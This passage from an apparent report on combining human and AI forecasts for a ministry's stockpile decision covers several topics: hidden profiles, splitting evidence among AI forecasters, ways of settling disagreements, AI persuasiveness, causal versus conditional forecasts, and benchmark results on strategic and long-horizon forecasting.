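Instead of looking for different models, a team can give its members different things to read. But groups often fail to share what only one member knows. In experiments published in 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, most groups chose the strongest candidate. In other groups, every member knew the strongest candidate's weaknesses, but each knew only some of the strengths. Most of these groups chose a weaker candidate, even though their members together had all the information. Psychologists call this distribution of information a hidden profile.

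Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each of three analysts has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Members also arrive preferring the wrong answer, so the facts they all share seem to confirm it.

The ministry's five clues about the neighbour can form a hidden profile. Suppose three analysts all know about the renewed supply contract and the budget, which both count against a ban. Only one knows about the export inspectors, one about the refinery and one about the minister's speech. With the same likelihoods and starting probabilities as before, Bayes' rule gives:

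| What the analyst knows | Chance of a ban |
|---|---|
| Contract, budget and inspectors | 36% |
| Contract, budget and refinery | 13% |
| Contract, budget and speech | 11% |
| Average of the three figures | 20% |
| All five clues together | 53% |

No analyst's estimate passes the 40% threshold for recommending the stockpile, and neither does the average or median. Only an estimate based on the pooled clues does. Averaging cancels unrelated errors, but here each analyst has reasoned correctly from incomplete evidence. A Delphi panel that feeds back only numbers would fail in the same way, because nobody could learn about the inspectors from a 36% estimate.

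Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, split evidence on purpose among AI forecasters. They collected up to 20 documents for each of 250 Polymarket questions and 231 from a benchmark called FutureX. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini all read the most relevant half, and the researchers dealt the remaining documents out among them. After a first forecast, the copies exchanged arguments and the documents they had cited, but no probabilities, and forecast again. The comparison panels read everything. These are the Brier scores before a final correction for overconfidence:

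| | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| All read everything, exchange arguments and probabilities | 0.182 | 0.243 |
| All read everything, exchange arguments only | 0.165 | 0.243 |
| Split evidence, exchange arguments only | 0.165 | 0.221 |
| Always forecasting the set's own share of "yes" outcomes | 0.178 | 0.229 |

The split-evidence panel scored about 9% better than the panel that read and exchanged everything. Li and colleagues report gains of 13% and 18%, but these include the final correction, which they tuned on the Polymarket questions. They credit the split for most of the gain, but in their table the gain on Polymarket came entirely from hiding the probabilities, and the gain on FutureX entirely from splitting the evidence.

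Exchanging arguments added little. On Polymarket, a split-evidence panel whose members never conferred scored 0.170, not significantly worse than the 0.165 of the panel that did (lower is better). Most of the benefit of splitting the evidence seems to come from preventing herding. When all three copies read everything and exchanged probabilities, one round of discussion removed about three-quarters of their disagreement. In one example, all three relied on the same misleading document and made the same wrong forecast. The split panel recovered because one copy had read different evidence and reached a different view.

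Li and colleagues also give a proof that splitting evidence makes the average more accurate, but the proof compares teams whose members each read the same number of documents. Under its assumptions, a team in which everyone reads everything would be more accurate than the split team. The split team's average would have 25% higher error variance, because it gives documents that only one member reads a third of the weight of those that all three read. The case for splitting evidence therefore depends on readers herding or running out of time.

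Analysts do both. Each of the ministry's ten analysts could read a short common briefing that defines the ban and lists the main events, and then one source that nobody else has covered, such as customs data, budget papers or regional newspapers. Each analyst's assistant should search that analyst's source too, or the assistants will all find the same stories again. Each analyst would then share the facts supporting a figure before sharing the figure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, when sources are split this way, an analyst who has only outdated or planted material may become confidently wrong.

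### When variety lowers accuracy

The test of whether an analyst is worth averaging with a machine extends to adding a forecaster to a whole team. Suppose the average of n forecasters has error variance V. A newcomer has error variance v, and their errors have covariance c with the team's average. Adding the newcomer with equal weight helps only if

$$v + 2nc < (2n + 1)V$$

If five models each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, the error variance of their average is V = 0.68. Adding a sixth member whose errors also have a correlation of 0.6 with each of theirs makes the average worse if its typical error is more than 6% larger than theirs. If that correlation is only 0.2, its typical error can be almost twice as large as theirs before the average gets worse.

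*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) found that the model whose errors were least correlated with a prediction market's was too inaccurate for that difference to help. Ten models forecast 150 questions from the prediction market Kalshi at five points in each market's life, without seeing the price. Intellect-3's errors had the lowest correlation with the market's (0.19), but its Brier score was 53% worse than the market's. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 7% worse than the market. The best pair, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, was 4% worse, and every leading pair included Claude.

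Large pools run into the same limit, as happened when Metaculus combined all 274 bots. The ministry can avoid it by scoring each model and analyst on past questions and averaging only the forecasts of those who pass. It should still ask the others what they know. The analyst who noticed the export inspectors may be a poor forecaster, but the team can use that observation without giving the analyst's probability any weight.

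## Who should settle disagreements between people and models?

After the ministry has scored its forecasters and dropped the weak ones from its average, the rest will still disagree. Suppose the analyst who noticed the export inspectors puts the chance of a ban at 80%, while the AI forecaster, which found no draft law, puts it at 5%. The ministry should buy its stockpile if the chance is above 40%, so it can't act on both figures. Adjudication is the step that settles such conflicts.

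Not every disagreement needs to be settled. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) describes a rule for requesting human input wherever a person and an AI are likely to differ most, regardless of whether settling the difference would improve the prediction. The ministry can work out in money whether a disagreement matters, because a wrong choice costs it €100 million times the gap between the true probability and 40%. If the two estimates are 25% and 5%, neither justifies buying, so nobody needs to settle the disagreement. If they are 35% and 45%, and one of them is right, a wrong choice costs €5 million. If they are 80% and 5%, and one of them is right, it costs €40 million or €35 million, which justifies spending an afternoon on the disagreement.

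The ministry could settle the conflict in five ways.

| Who or what settles it | What the judge sees | Who answers for the result | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior person | Both figures, the arguments and usually the authors' names | That person | Follows rank, polish or the longer argument |
| A fixed rule, such as an average | Only the figures | Whoever chose the rule | Ignores the reasons behind each figure |
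| A second person who breaks the tie | The question and the evidence, but not the other answers | An official who chose the final answer | Repeats the first person's mistakes |
| A supervising model | Every forecast and its reasoning, plus whatever it searches for | The official who adopted the system | Overrates unusual forecasts and drifts towards earlier answers |
| A market | Traders see the price and their own information | Nobody in particular | Has too few traders, or gives the wrong ones most of the money |

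### Averaging by a fixed rule

The obvious rule is to average the two probabilities. Here that gives 42.5%, so the ministry would just decide to buy. Another rule averages the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 80% means odds of 4 and 5% means odds of 1/19. Their natural logarithms are 1.39 and −2.94, which average −0.78. Converting back gives

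$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.78}} = 0.31$$

At 31%, the ministry would keep its money. The two rules give different results because the log-odds rule gives extreme figures much more weight. Moving a forecast from 5% to 1% hardly changes an average of probabilities, but it moves the odds against a ban from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1. The extra weight is justified if the forecaster has good grounds for being so sure. But if the AI forecaster had misread the question and answered 0.1%, the log-odds rule would give 6% and the ordinary average 40%. A ministry with only two or three forecasters of unknown reliability is safer with the ordinary average.

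The choice of how to combine forecasts matters less when there are more of them. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that makes ten separate forecasts of each question. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the mean of the ten had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and the mean without the highest and lowest forecasts 0.1142. One forecast picked at random scored 0.1182.

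Moving the average further from 50% helped more than any of these choices. The method multiplies the average's log-odds by a constant, the same correction that builders of AI forecasters use for calibration. Alur and colleagues took the constant √3 (about 1.73) from earlier work to avoid tuning it on their own test, and it improved the mean's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The correction works because language models tend to hedge. But when a middling average comes from two confident forecasters who contradict each other, hedging isn't the problem. The correction would still turn the ministry's 31% into 21%, even though nobody had learned anything new about the neighbour.

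A rule also can't account for whether the AI forecaster knew about the inspectors. If the forecaster didn't know, the ministry should give it that fact and ask for a new forecast before averaging the forecasts.

### A second person breaks the tie

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and a model answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person gives the final answer. The ministry's question would be whether a ban is more than 40% likely.

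Suppose each person is right with probability p and the model with probability m, and their errors are unrelated. The tree can reach the right answer by three routes. The first person and the model are both right (pm). The first person is right, the model is wrong and the second person is right (p × (1 − m) × p). Or the first person is wrong, while the model and the second person are right ((1 − p) × m × p). Adding these and simplifying gives

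$$\text{accuracy of the tree} = p^2 + 2mp(1-p)$$

If people are right with probability 0.70 and the model with probability 0.80, the tree is right with probability 0.49 + 0.336 = 0.826. A vote among three people follows the same formula with p in place of m, which gives 0.784. The tree is therefore more accurate than the vote exactly when the model is more accurate than the people.

The tree also takes less work. It needs a second person only when the first disagrees with the model, which happens with probability p(1 − m) + (1 − p)m = 0.38, so it uses an average of 1.38 people per question. A majority vote among three people, with the third called only to break a tie, uses an average of 2.42.

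| Model's accuracy | Three people voting | Tree | Model alone | People the tree uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.784 | 0.742 | 0.60 | 1.46 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.70 | 1.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.784 | 0.826 | 0.80 | 1.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.784 | 0.868 | 0.90 | 1.34 |

With the model at 0.90, the ministry would do better without the people. To find where this begins, note that the tree overrules the model only when both people independently go against it. That helps if the people are right and the model wrong, with probability p²(1 − m), and hurts if the people are wrong and the model right, with probability (1 − p)²m. The two are equal when

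$$m = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

For people with an accuracy of 0.70, the threshold is 0.49/0.58 = 0.845. This is also the probability that two such people are right when they agree, so the tree beats the model alone as long as two agreeing people are more reliable than the model. The threshold drops quickly as people become less accurate. It is 0.69 for people with an accuracy of 0.60, and a model more accurate than that does better alone.

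### Why the tree lost to the model every time

Berger and colleagues tried the tree on six existing datasets that held answers from people and models as well as the truth.

| Task | Cases | People | Tree's lead over three people voting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken through a dermoscope | 100 | 157 dermatologists | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, other photographs | 100 | 145 dermatologists | 8.5 |
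| Spotting deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
| Predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
| Geopolitical forecasts from a competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
| ForecastBench questions | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

The tree needed 28% to 44% fewer human answers than the vote, and beat even votes of 15 people. But in all six datasets the model alone was more accurate than the tree. This was true even for predicting rearrest, where the model was a simple statistical formula that used only the defendant's age and number of earlier crimes and was barely better than the people.

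Related errors explain much of this. Suppose the second person repeats the first person's answer some share c of the time and otherwise judges independently. The second person then sides with the model less often when the model is right and the first person is wrong. With people at 0.70 and the model at 0.80, the tree's accuracy becomes 0.826 − 0.126c, so it is less accurate than the model alone once c passes 0.21. At c = 0.3 the tree scores 0.788. If the model's answers are also related to the first person's to the same degree, it scores 0.772. The tree still beats the three-person vote, which falls to 0.741 because the three voters repeat one another too. In five of the six datasets, people's answers resembled one another's more than they resembled the model's.

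A real ministry might do somewhat worse than these figures. Berger and colleagues paired up answers that people had given on their own, so no "second person" knew of a dispute or was asked to settle one. An analyst consulted only when a colleague and the AI disagree will know there is a dispute, and may guess which side the head of department prefers. The ministry could hide which questions are disputed by also sending its tiebreakers questions on which everyone agreed.

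The tree's main advantage is accountability. At least one person must have reached each final answer independently, which Berger and colleagues think may allow organisations to use AI where law or public trust rules out full automation. In the table above, this requirement lowers accuracy by 3.2 points when the model is right 90% of the time. A minister may think that loss acceptable for a €40 million purchase but not for the ministry's hundreds of smaller questions.

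The tree compares better with the usual arrangement, in which one person answers, sees the AI's advice and decides whether to switch. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger reports that tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes in which it was right, whereas people who received it as advice took it up in only 34%. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreakers rejected its answer 47% of the time and the advised people 80%. So the tiebreakers do better as long as the AI is right in more than about 47% of disputes:

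$$0.71q + 0.47(1-q) > 0.34q + 0.80(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > 0.47$$

People who hadn't given a first answer weren't much better than the advised people at telling good AI answers from bad ones. They backed the AI 18 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 14 points for the advised people. Most of their gain came from having no answer of their own to defend against an AI that was right 77% of the time overall.

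### A supervising model reconciles the forecasts

Bridgewater's system uses another language model, the supervisor, to settle disagreements among its ten forecasts. The supervisor reads the reasoning behind each forecast, lists the points on which they disagree, and searches for evidence on those points, such as the correct base rate. It then makes a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change. The new forecast replaces the average of the ten only if that confidence is high.

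Alur and colleagues compared this supervisor with two simpler ones on the same 498 questions.

| How the system combined the ten forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor that searches for new evidence | 0.1125 |
| Simple mean, no supervisor | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that reads the forecasts and reasons about them | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |

The two supervisors that only read the forecasts did worse than the mean because they gave too much weight to unusual opinions. Only the supervisor that looked for new evidence beat the mean, and the gain was small. The full system, which combines that supervisor with the stretching correction, scored 0.1076, the same as the plain mean with that correction. A supervisor might matter more on a question like the ministry's, where one search could establish whether the neighbour has hired inspectors, but this benchmark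 doesn't show it.

These forecasts all came from one AI system, so the supervisor never had to choose between a person and a machine. The nearest test comes from mathematics. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three AI judges unanimously disagreed with a human grader about whether certain proofs should pass. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, judged 40 of these disputes blind and sided with the AI judges in 18 and the human in 22. Many of the disputes were about how strict to be, for example whether a competitor may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A stronger model can't look up the answer to that kind of question, which is also the kind a forecaster faces when deciding how much weight a minister's speech deserves.

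Earlier scores and labels can anchor a supervising model too. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that most AI judges marked a text down after seeing a random low score. They also tested real decisions from a company that checks messaging campaigns for forbidden content. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of an older model's 222 wrong labels when it judged the messages afresh, and 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label. On 219 other messages, which the older model had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the researchers inserted a false earlier label.

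Telling the judge to ignore the earlier verdict worked in one test and failed in another. The warning removed the loss of accuracy on the 219 messages. But when GPT-4.1 scored a text out of five, the earlier score caused a loss of 0.43 points without a warning and 0.46 with one. Making the model reason step by step raised the loss to 0.63. It is safer to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt. That is awkward for a supervisor, whose job is to read earlier forecasts, but the ministry could give it the points in dispute and the evidence for each, and withhold the 80% and 5% forecasts.

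### A market prices the difference

A prediction market settles a disagreement by letting each side bet. If a contract that pays €1 if there is a ban costs 30 cents, an analyst who puts the chance of a ban at 80% should buy, and an AI forecaster that puts it at 5% should sell. The price stops moving when neither side wants to bet more or one side runs out of money, so whoever stakes the most has the most influence on it.

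In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had people and software agents trade in the same markets to predict whether 30 published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. The agents were simple traders trained on 402 earlier replications, not language models. Ninety-seven researchers traded alongside them in 12-hour sessions in April 2023, with $25 per person and $500 per agent in each market. The table gives the average gap between the closing price and the outcome (1 if the finding replicated, 0 if not), so lower is better.

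| Field (five findings each) | People and agents | Agents only | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.411 | 0.452 | 0.414 |
| Sociology | 0.424 | 0.472 | 0.536 |
| Psychology | 0.523 | 0.528 | 0.378 |
| Marketing | 0.490 | 0.430 | not run |
| Political science | 0.386 | 0.480 | not run |
| Education | 0.488 | 0.458 | not run |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets of people and agents consistently matched or beat markets of either alone. The table doesn't support this. Always answering 50% would give an error of 0.500, and across the six fields the mixed markets averaged 0.454 and the agents 0.470. In the three fields with all three kinds of market, people alone averaged 0.443 and the mixed markets 0.453. The worst human result, in sociology, also looks doubtful because it depends on a closing price of 0.23 for a finding that, according to the same row, the market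 predicted would replicate. If the price was really 0.77, the human error in sociology drops from 0.536 to 0.428, level with the mixed market's.

*PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, a public review by Chocolate Lobster (a pseudonym), Huang and colleagues (2026), adds that the agents predicted "will replicate" for all 30 findings, at prices between about 0.62 and 0.76. Beating a trader that always gives the same answer is weak evidence for mixed markets. The reviewers also note that five findings per field are too few to rank anything. Getting people to trade is a practical difficulty. Some participants in the experiment made no trades, and ten analysts with other work to do would probably trade even less.

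The ministry could instead blend its own forecast with the price from a large public market, when there is one. Alur and colleagues tested this on 1,610 forecasts drawn from 322 busy prediction markets. Their system scored 0.126 (lower is better), the market price scored 0.111, and a blend with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. On 76 easier questions, the system beat the market price, and blending in the price made the system's forecasts slightly worse.

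A newer test points the other way. *ForecastGym* (2026) reports that four models' average forecast scored 0.219 and the market price 0.176. Giving the models half the weight produced 0.189, and giving them a fifth produced 0.179, so neither blend beat the price. Nor would a smaller weight have done so. The Brier score of a blend is a quadratic function of the models' weight w, and the published scores fix the curve at roughly

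$$0.176 + 0.009w + 0.034w^2$$

which rises from the start. Whether a machine adds anything to a price thus depends on its knowing something the traders don't, and Bridgewater's system, with its extensive news search, evidently did.

Market prices are hard to beat because traders keep reacting to news and to one another. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that an average of language models had about twice the market's Brier score, a measure of forecast error. Earlier work had found such averages about as accurate as a human crowd whose members each forecast once, separately, much as the models do. A dispute inside the ministry resembles that one-off panel more than a market, so the models' loss to the market is weak evidence about who is right when an analyst and a model disagree about a mineral nobody trades bets on.

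### A senior person decides

In most ministries the head of department would settle the matter. A minister then knows whom to question, and the head can weigh things that a formula can't, such as whether the analyst has a source in the neighbour's customs service. Unlike the tiebreaker, the head hears both cases before deciding, and may favour the side that argues better.

AI models can now be more persuasive in text conversations than elite human debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change strangers' views on British policy questions in short text conversations. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for bonuses. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more.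 The gap narrowed but did not close after the debaters had eight hours of coaching in which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their own conversations.

The AI's advantage came from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). Whether listeners thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was false (correlation 0.05).

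These were paid volunteers with opinions about policy, and a head of department who knows the mineral trade may be harder to sway. But an earlier experiment found the same weakness on questions with right answers, some of them forecasts. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz with two possible answers per question while a chat partner argued for the right or wrong answer, chosen at random. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Those chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 82.4% right when it argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one.

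Those two figures average 68.8%, so hearing a skilled advocate who might be on either side made people no more accurate than working alone. It did make them more confident, at 78.9% on average against 66.5% for people who worked alone. A head of department who finds the model's case for 5% compelling has learned only that the model can produce persuasive arguments, which was already known. The same would hold if the model had been told to play devil's advocate.

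The ministry can take some of this advantage away. It can give both sides the same half page, so that neither gains by writing more, ask for dated, sourced facts that somebody can check, and remove the names. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark about checking claims in peer reviews, a person settled disagreements between two AI annotators after seeing the claim, the source material and both answers in random order, without the models' names. The person backed GPT-5-mini in about 49% of disputes and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 41%. In roughly one in ten, neither answer was right and the person supplied a third. A head of department who may only choose between estimates of 80% and 5% can't do that, although the right figure may well lie between them.

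Names also influence AI judges. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a study in which language models' agreement with an identical text fell from 95% to 15% when the researchers attributed it to a different source. But hiding authors' names also removes useful information, because a forecaster with a good record deserves more weight than one without. The ministry could replace the name at the top of the page with the author's Brier score on past questions.

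## Do results on short, checkable questions carry over to strategic analysis?

A forecaster's past Brier score helps the head of department only if skill on past questions carries over to the current one. Almost all the evidence on accuracy comes from questions that resolve within months, because researchers can't score a forecast until they know the outcome. This includes the evidence from ForecastBench, the Metaculus matches and the tournaments that identified superforecasters. The ministry's question about an export ban within twelve months is much like the questions used there, but the decision it informs is harder to test.

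### What strategy adds

A forecast covers only the question someone chose to ask. A minister with a perfect forecast of whether a neighbouring country will ban exports could still be surprised if it taxes them, stalls licences or sells first to a friendlier buyer. Good Judgment lists formulating the right questions among the skills that ForecastBench doesn't measure.

From 2022 to 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a method called conditional trees on the risks of advanced AI. Forecasters look for an early event that would change their forecast of a later one. Suppose the analysts think a ban is 30% likely, and that the neighbour has a 20% chance of publishing a draft export law by June. If a ban would be 70% likely with the draft published and 20% likely without it (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30), the draft's publication is worth forecasting, because it would raise the probability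 of a ban above the ministry's 40% threshold.

The minister also needs to know what effects the ministry's own choice will have. If the ministry decides to build a stockpile, the neighbour might drop the idea of a ban because the stockpile would weaken its effect, or rush the ban through before the stockpile arrives. Some decisions, such as financing a mine elsewhere, depend on demand ten years from now. Some judgments can never be checked, such as whether the neighbour's president sees the mineral mainly as leverage or as income.

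### The arguments about transfer

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) present the arguments on each side. Optimists think that strategy is largely a matter of weighing many weak signals at once. They argue that models have absorbed far more cases than any manager and give more consistent answers than people, who often judge the same facts differently on different days.

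Sceptics such as Felin and Zenger reply that good strategies start from a new theory of cause and effect, which nobody can extract from old data. They add that the probabilities are sometimes unknown and that managers rely on know-how they have never written down. Good Judgment's Warren Hatch told the New York Times that when data is sparse and conditions are changing, machines are "backward looking by definition".

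Much of this applies to people too. Harford recalls that when Tetlock collected experts' predictions for his 2005 book, the specialists did barely better than chance. So sceptics have to show that AI gets worse on strategic questions by more than the ministry's analysts do. Their best argument is that analysts have unwritten knowledge, but the ministry can remove some of that advantage by writing the knowledge down, as when an analyst tells the AI about the export inspectors.

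### The venture tournament

The closest test of AI on a strategic judgment involved predicting which new ventures would attract money. In autumn 2025, Csaszar and colleagues took 30 live technology projects from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training data ended, and nobody yet knew how much they would raise. GPT-5 summarized each project in about 500 words, leaving out the project's name and the money raised so far.

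About twenty models each judged every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for 870 comparisons, and their choices were used to rank the projects. In addition, 346 people with management experience judged three pairs each, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera. The researchers deposited all the predictions in a public archive before the outcomes were known. A rank correlation of 1 means a ranking exactly matched the order of money raised, and 0 means it had no relation to the money raised.

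| Who ranked the projects | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by their top five, as a share of the true top five's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Average model | 0.51 | | |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| The 346 managers together | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Best model and best investor combined | 0.67 | | |

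Combining the best investor with the best model gave a worse ranking than the model alone. Combining the two best models gave 0.77, a gain too small to distinguish from luck. Larger groups, whether of models, people or both, all did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The best model's lead over the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063), and the researchers identified both after seeing the results. An average model did about as well as the best of the three investors and much better than the weakest. That is still impressive, though the investors were current or recent business-school students with experience in finance or consulting, not veteran venture capitalists.

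The models do less well in the last column. The managers' combined ranking was poor overall, but their top five included most of the big successes. Csaszar and colleagues' figures imply that the five most successful projects raised about $1.17 million, and that one of them raised 41% of it. This measure therefore depends heavily on whether an evaluator spotted that one project, which isn't enough to settle who is better at spotting winners.

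A firm would also have had to choose a model without knowing which would be most accurate. The two Claude models ranked near the bottom, although they did well on general tests. When the researchers repeated the exercise on 26 other projects, the new accuracy ranking had a correlation of only 0.54 with the first. A firm may therefore still want to average several models, even though the average would have been less accurate than the best model.

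The tournament shares some features with strategic analysis. The evaluators compared real options using incomplete descriptions, and the outcomes varied from $10 to $481,926. But the outcomes were known within weeks, thousands of strangers determined them, and no rival responded to anybody's choice. The evaluators also couldn't affect the results, whereas a ministry that forecasts a dispute is also a party to it. No one worked with a model, so the result concerns averaging and doesn't rule out gains from collaboration with one.

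### What happens if, and what happens because

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another occurs. A causal forecast gives the chance if somebody makes the other event occur. The same event can raise the chance in one forecast and lower it in the other.

| | Relations are tense | Relations are calm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this state | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the ministry buys the stockpile | 80% | 10% |
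| Chance of a ban if it buys | 50% | 8% |
| Chance of a ban if it doesn't | 60% | 10% |

Buying makes a ban less likely whether relations are tense or calm. But the ministry mostly buys when relations are tense, so news of a purchase raises the chance of tension from 30% to 77%. Writing z for the state of relations, the two forecasts are

$$P(\text{ban}\mid\text{buy}) = \sum_z P(z\mid\text{buy})\,P(\text{ban}\mid\text{buy},z) \qquad P(\text{ban}\mid do(\text{buy})) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(\text{ban}\mid\text{buy},z)$$

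The causal forecast of a ban is 21% if the ministry buys and 25% if it doesn't. The conditional forecast is 41% if it buys and 14% if it doesn't, so a minister could easily conclude from it that buying provokes a ban.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports that the company asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage, first if the United States passed a pause on training advanced AI by the end of 2026, then if it didn't. The model answered 62% and 8%. It gave a pause only a 1.5% chance, and reasoned that Congress would pass one so quickly only after some great shock, which would probably have done the damage already. It didn't think the pause itself would cause a disaster. That is a sensible conditional forecast, but a senator who read only the two numbers would think a pause raised the risk and vote the wrong way.

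FutureSearch's remedy is to ask the AI to imagine being in the room advising the decision-maker, and to forecast each option separately, including how others would react. The company thinks this works when one identifiable person supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. The stockpile purchase fits those conditions fairly well. However, FutureSearch sells the product, and it supports the method with its own reading of the AI's reasoning, not with scored outcomes.

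There is little evidence on conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on them about a year before his November 2026 article and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The specialists he spoke to thought AI had improved but still trailed the best superforecasters, and they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. They expected better measurements within months. They also suggested building a causal forecast from many conditional ones, by asking about every combination of the other factors that matter. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but only moderately expensive for AI. Nobody has published a study of how well this works.

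A decision that rests on several linked forecasts also needs them to be consistent with one another. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) put related questions separately to a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 100%, but the reported error implies that the forecaster's answers typically missed by about 22 points. The researchers then trained a small model to read the related forecasts together, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise them. Contradictions fell by 82% to 90%, and the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138. Only adjusting the numbers until they were consistent improved the score much less. The ministry can run a simple version of the check by asking its AI separately for the chance of a ban and the chance of no ban.

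### Replaying history in a strategy game

Nobody can rerun the year to see what would have happened without the stockpile. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free strategy game similar to *Civilization*, where a researcher can save a game, change one thing and continue playing. IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind Tetlock's tournament, proposed a similar test for human forecasters in 2017.

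*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) reported a pilot that paused games at turn 60, then either switched one civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. Nine models forecast the results from a written report. Telling the models about the change moved their average forecasts slightly towards what happened, by 0.013 to 0.062 on the Brier scale. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored 0.360 on questions about the switch to a republic, compared with 0.169 on ordinary questions. That is far worse than always answering 50%.

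Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) followed with a larger version in November, in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They replayed each of eight games 1,000 times from the same point, so they knew the true probability of every event and could measure each forecast's distance from it. They asked 24 models a question, revealed a true fact about what happened later, and asked again. When the fact mattered, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount, and on average updating did not improve accuracy.

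No model beat a simple base rate taken from the other games. The average squared gap between forecast and truth was 0.119 for the models and 0.064 for the base rate. A forecaster who knew the true starting probability and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015, so most of the models' error came from misjudging the starting situation rather than the effect of the new fact. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because they were given only a report of one game and ran at their lowest reasoning setting. The results don't describe the systems that matched superforecasters.

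The November version moved its causal questions from the strategy game Freeciv to a simulated epidemic. Models forecast new infections in regions of 5,000 people after a vaccination campaign, and all 23 models in the comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. This is encouraging, but a virus doesn't anticipate a health ministry's decisions and plan around them. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, so even the planned test would leave out an opponent who studies the other side's habits and adapts.

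### Long horizons and trends that break

More capable models can be worse at forecasting a quantity far ahead. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) asked models for a range of values instead of a yes or no. In Freeciv, more capable models gave better ranges 30 turns ahead but worse ones 210 turns ahead. The same reversal appeared in data on Covid-19, American house prices, hyperinflation and measles, all of which can grow at an accelerating rate and then turn. The stronger models kept forecasting growth and missed the turn. They looked better when the researchers scored the Freeciv forecasts on yes-or-no questions, so a ministry that tested its AI only on such questions would miss this weakness.

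In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s. It noted that a currency reform could halt the inflation but still extrapolated the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

The November paper seems to contradict this, as it found that models set their upper estimates too low. Outcomes should exceed a good 75th-percentile estimate 25% of the time, but in the measles data they did so 82% of the time at 20 weeks. Both findings can hold if models are usually a little too low and occasionally far too high, since one paper counts how often outcomes exceed the estimate and the other also penalises the size of each miss. The ministry shouldn't treat a model's ten-year range for mineral demand as a reliable limit on what could happen.

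### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters of AI progress made the opposite mistake and extrapolated too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | What happened |
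|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd's own forecast) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
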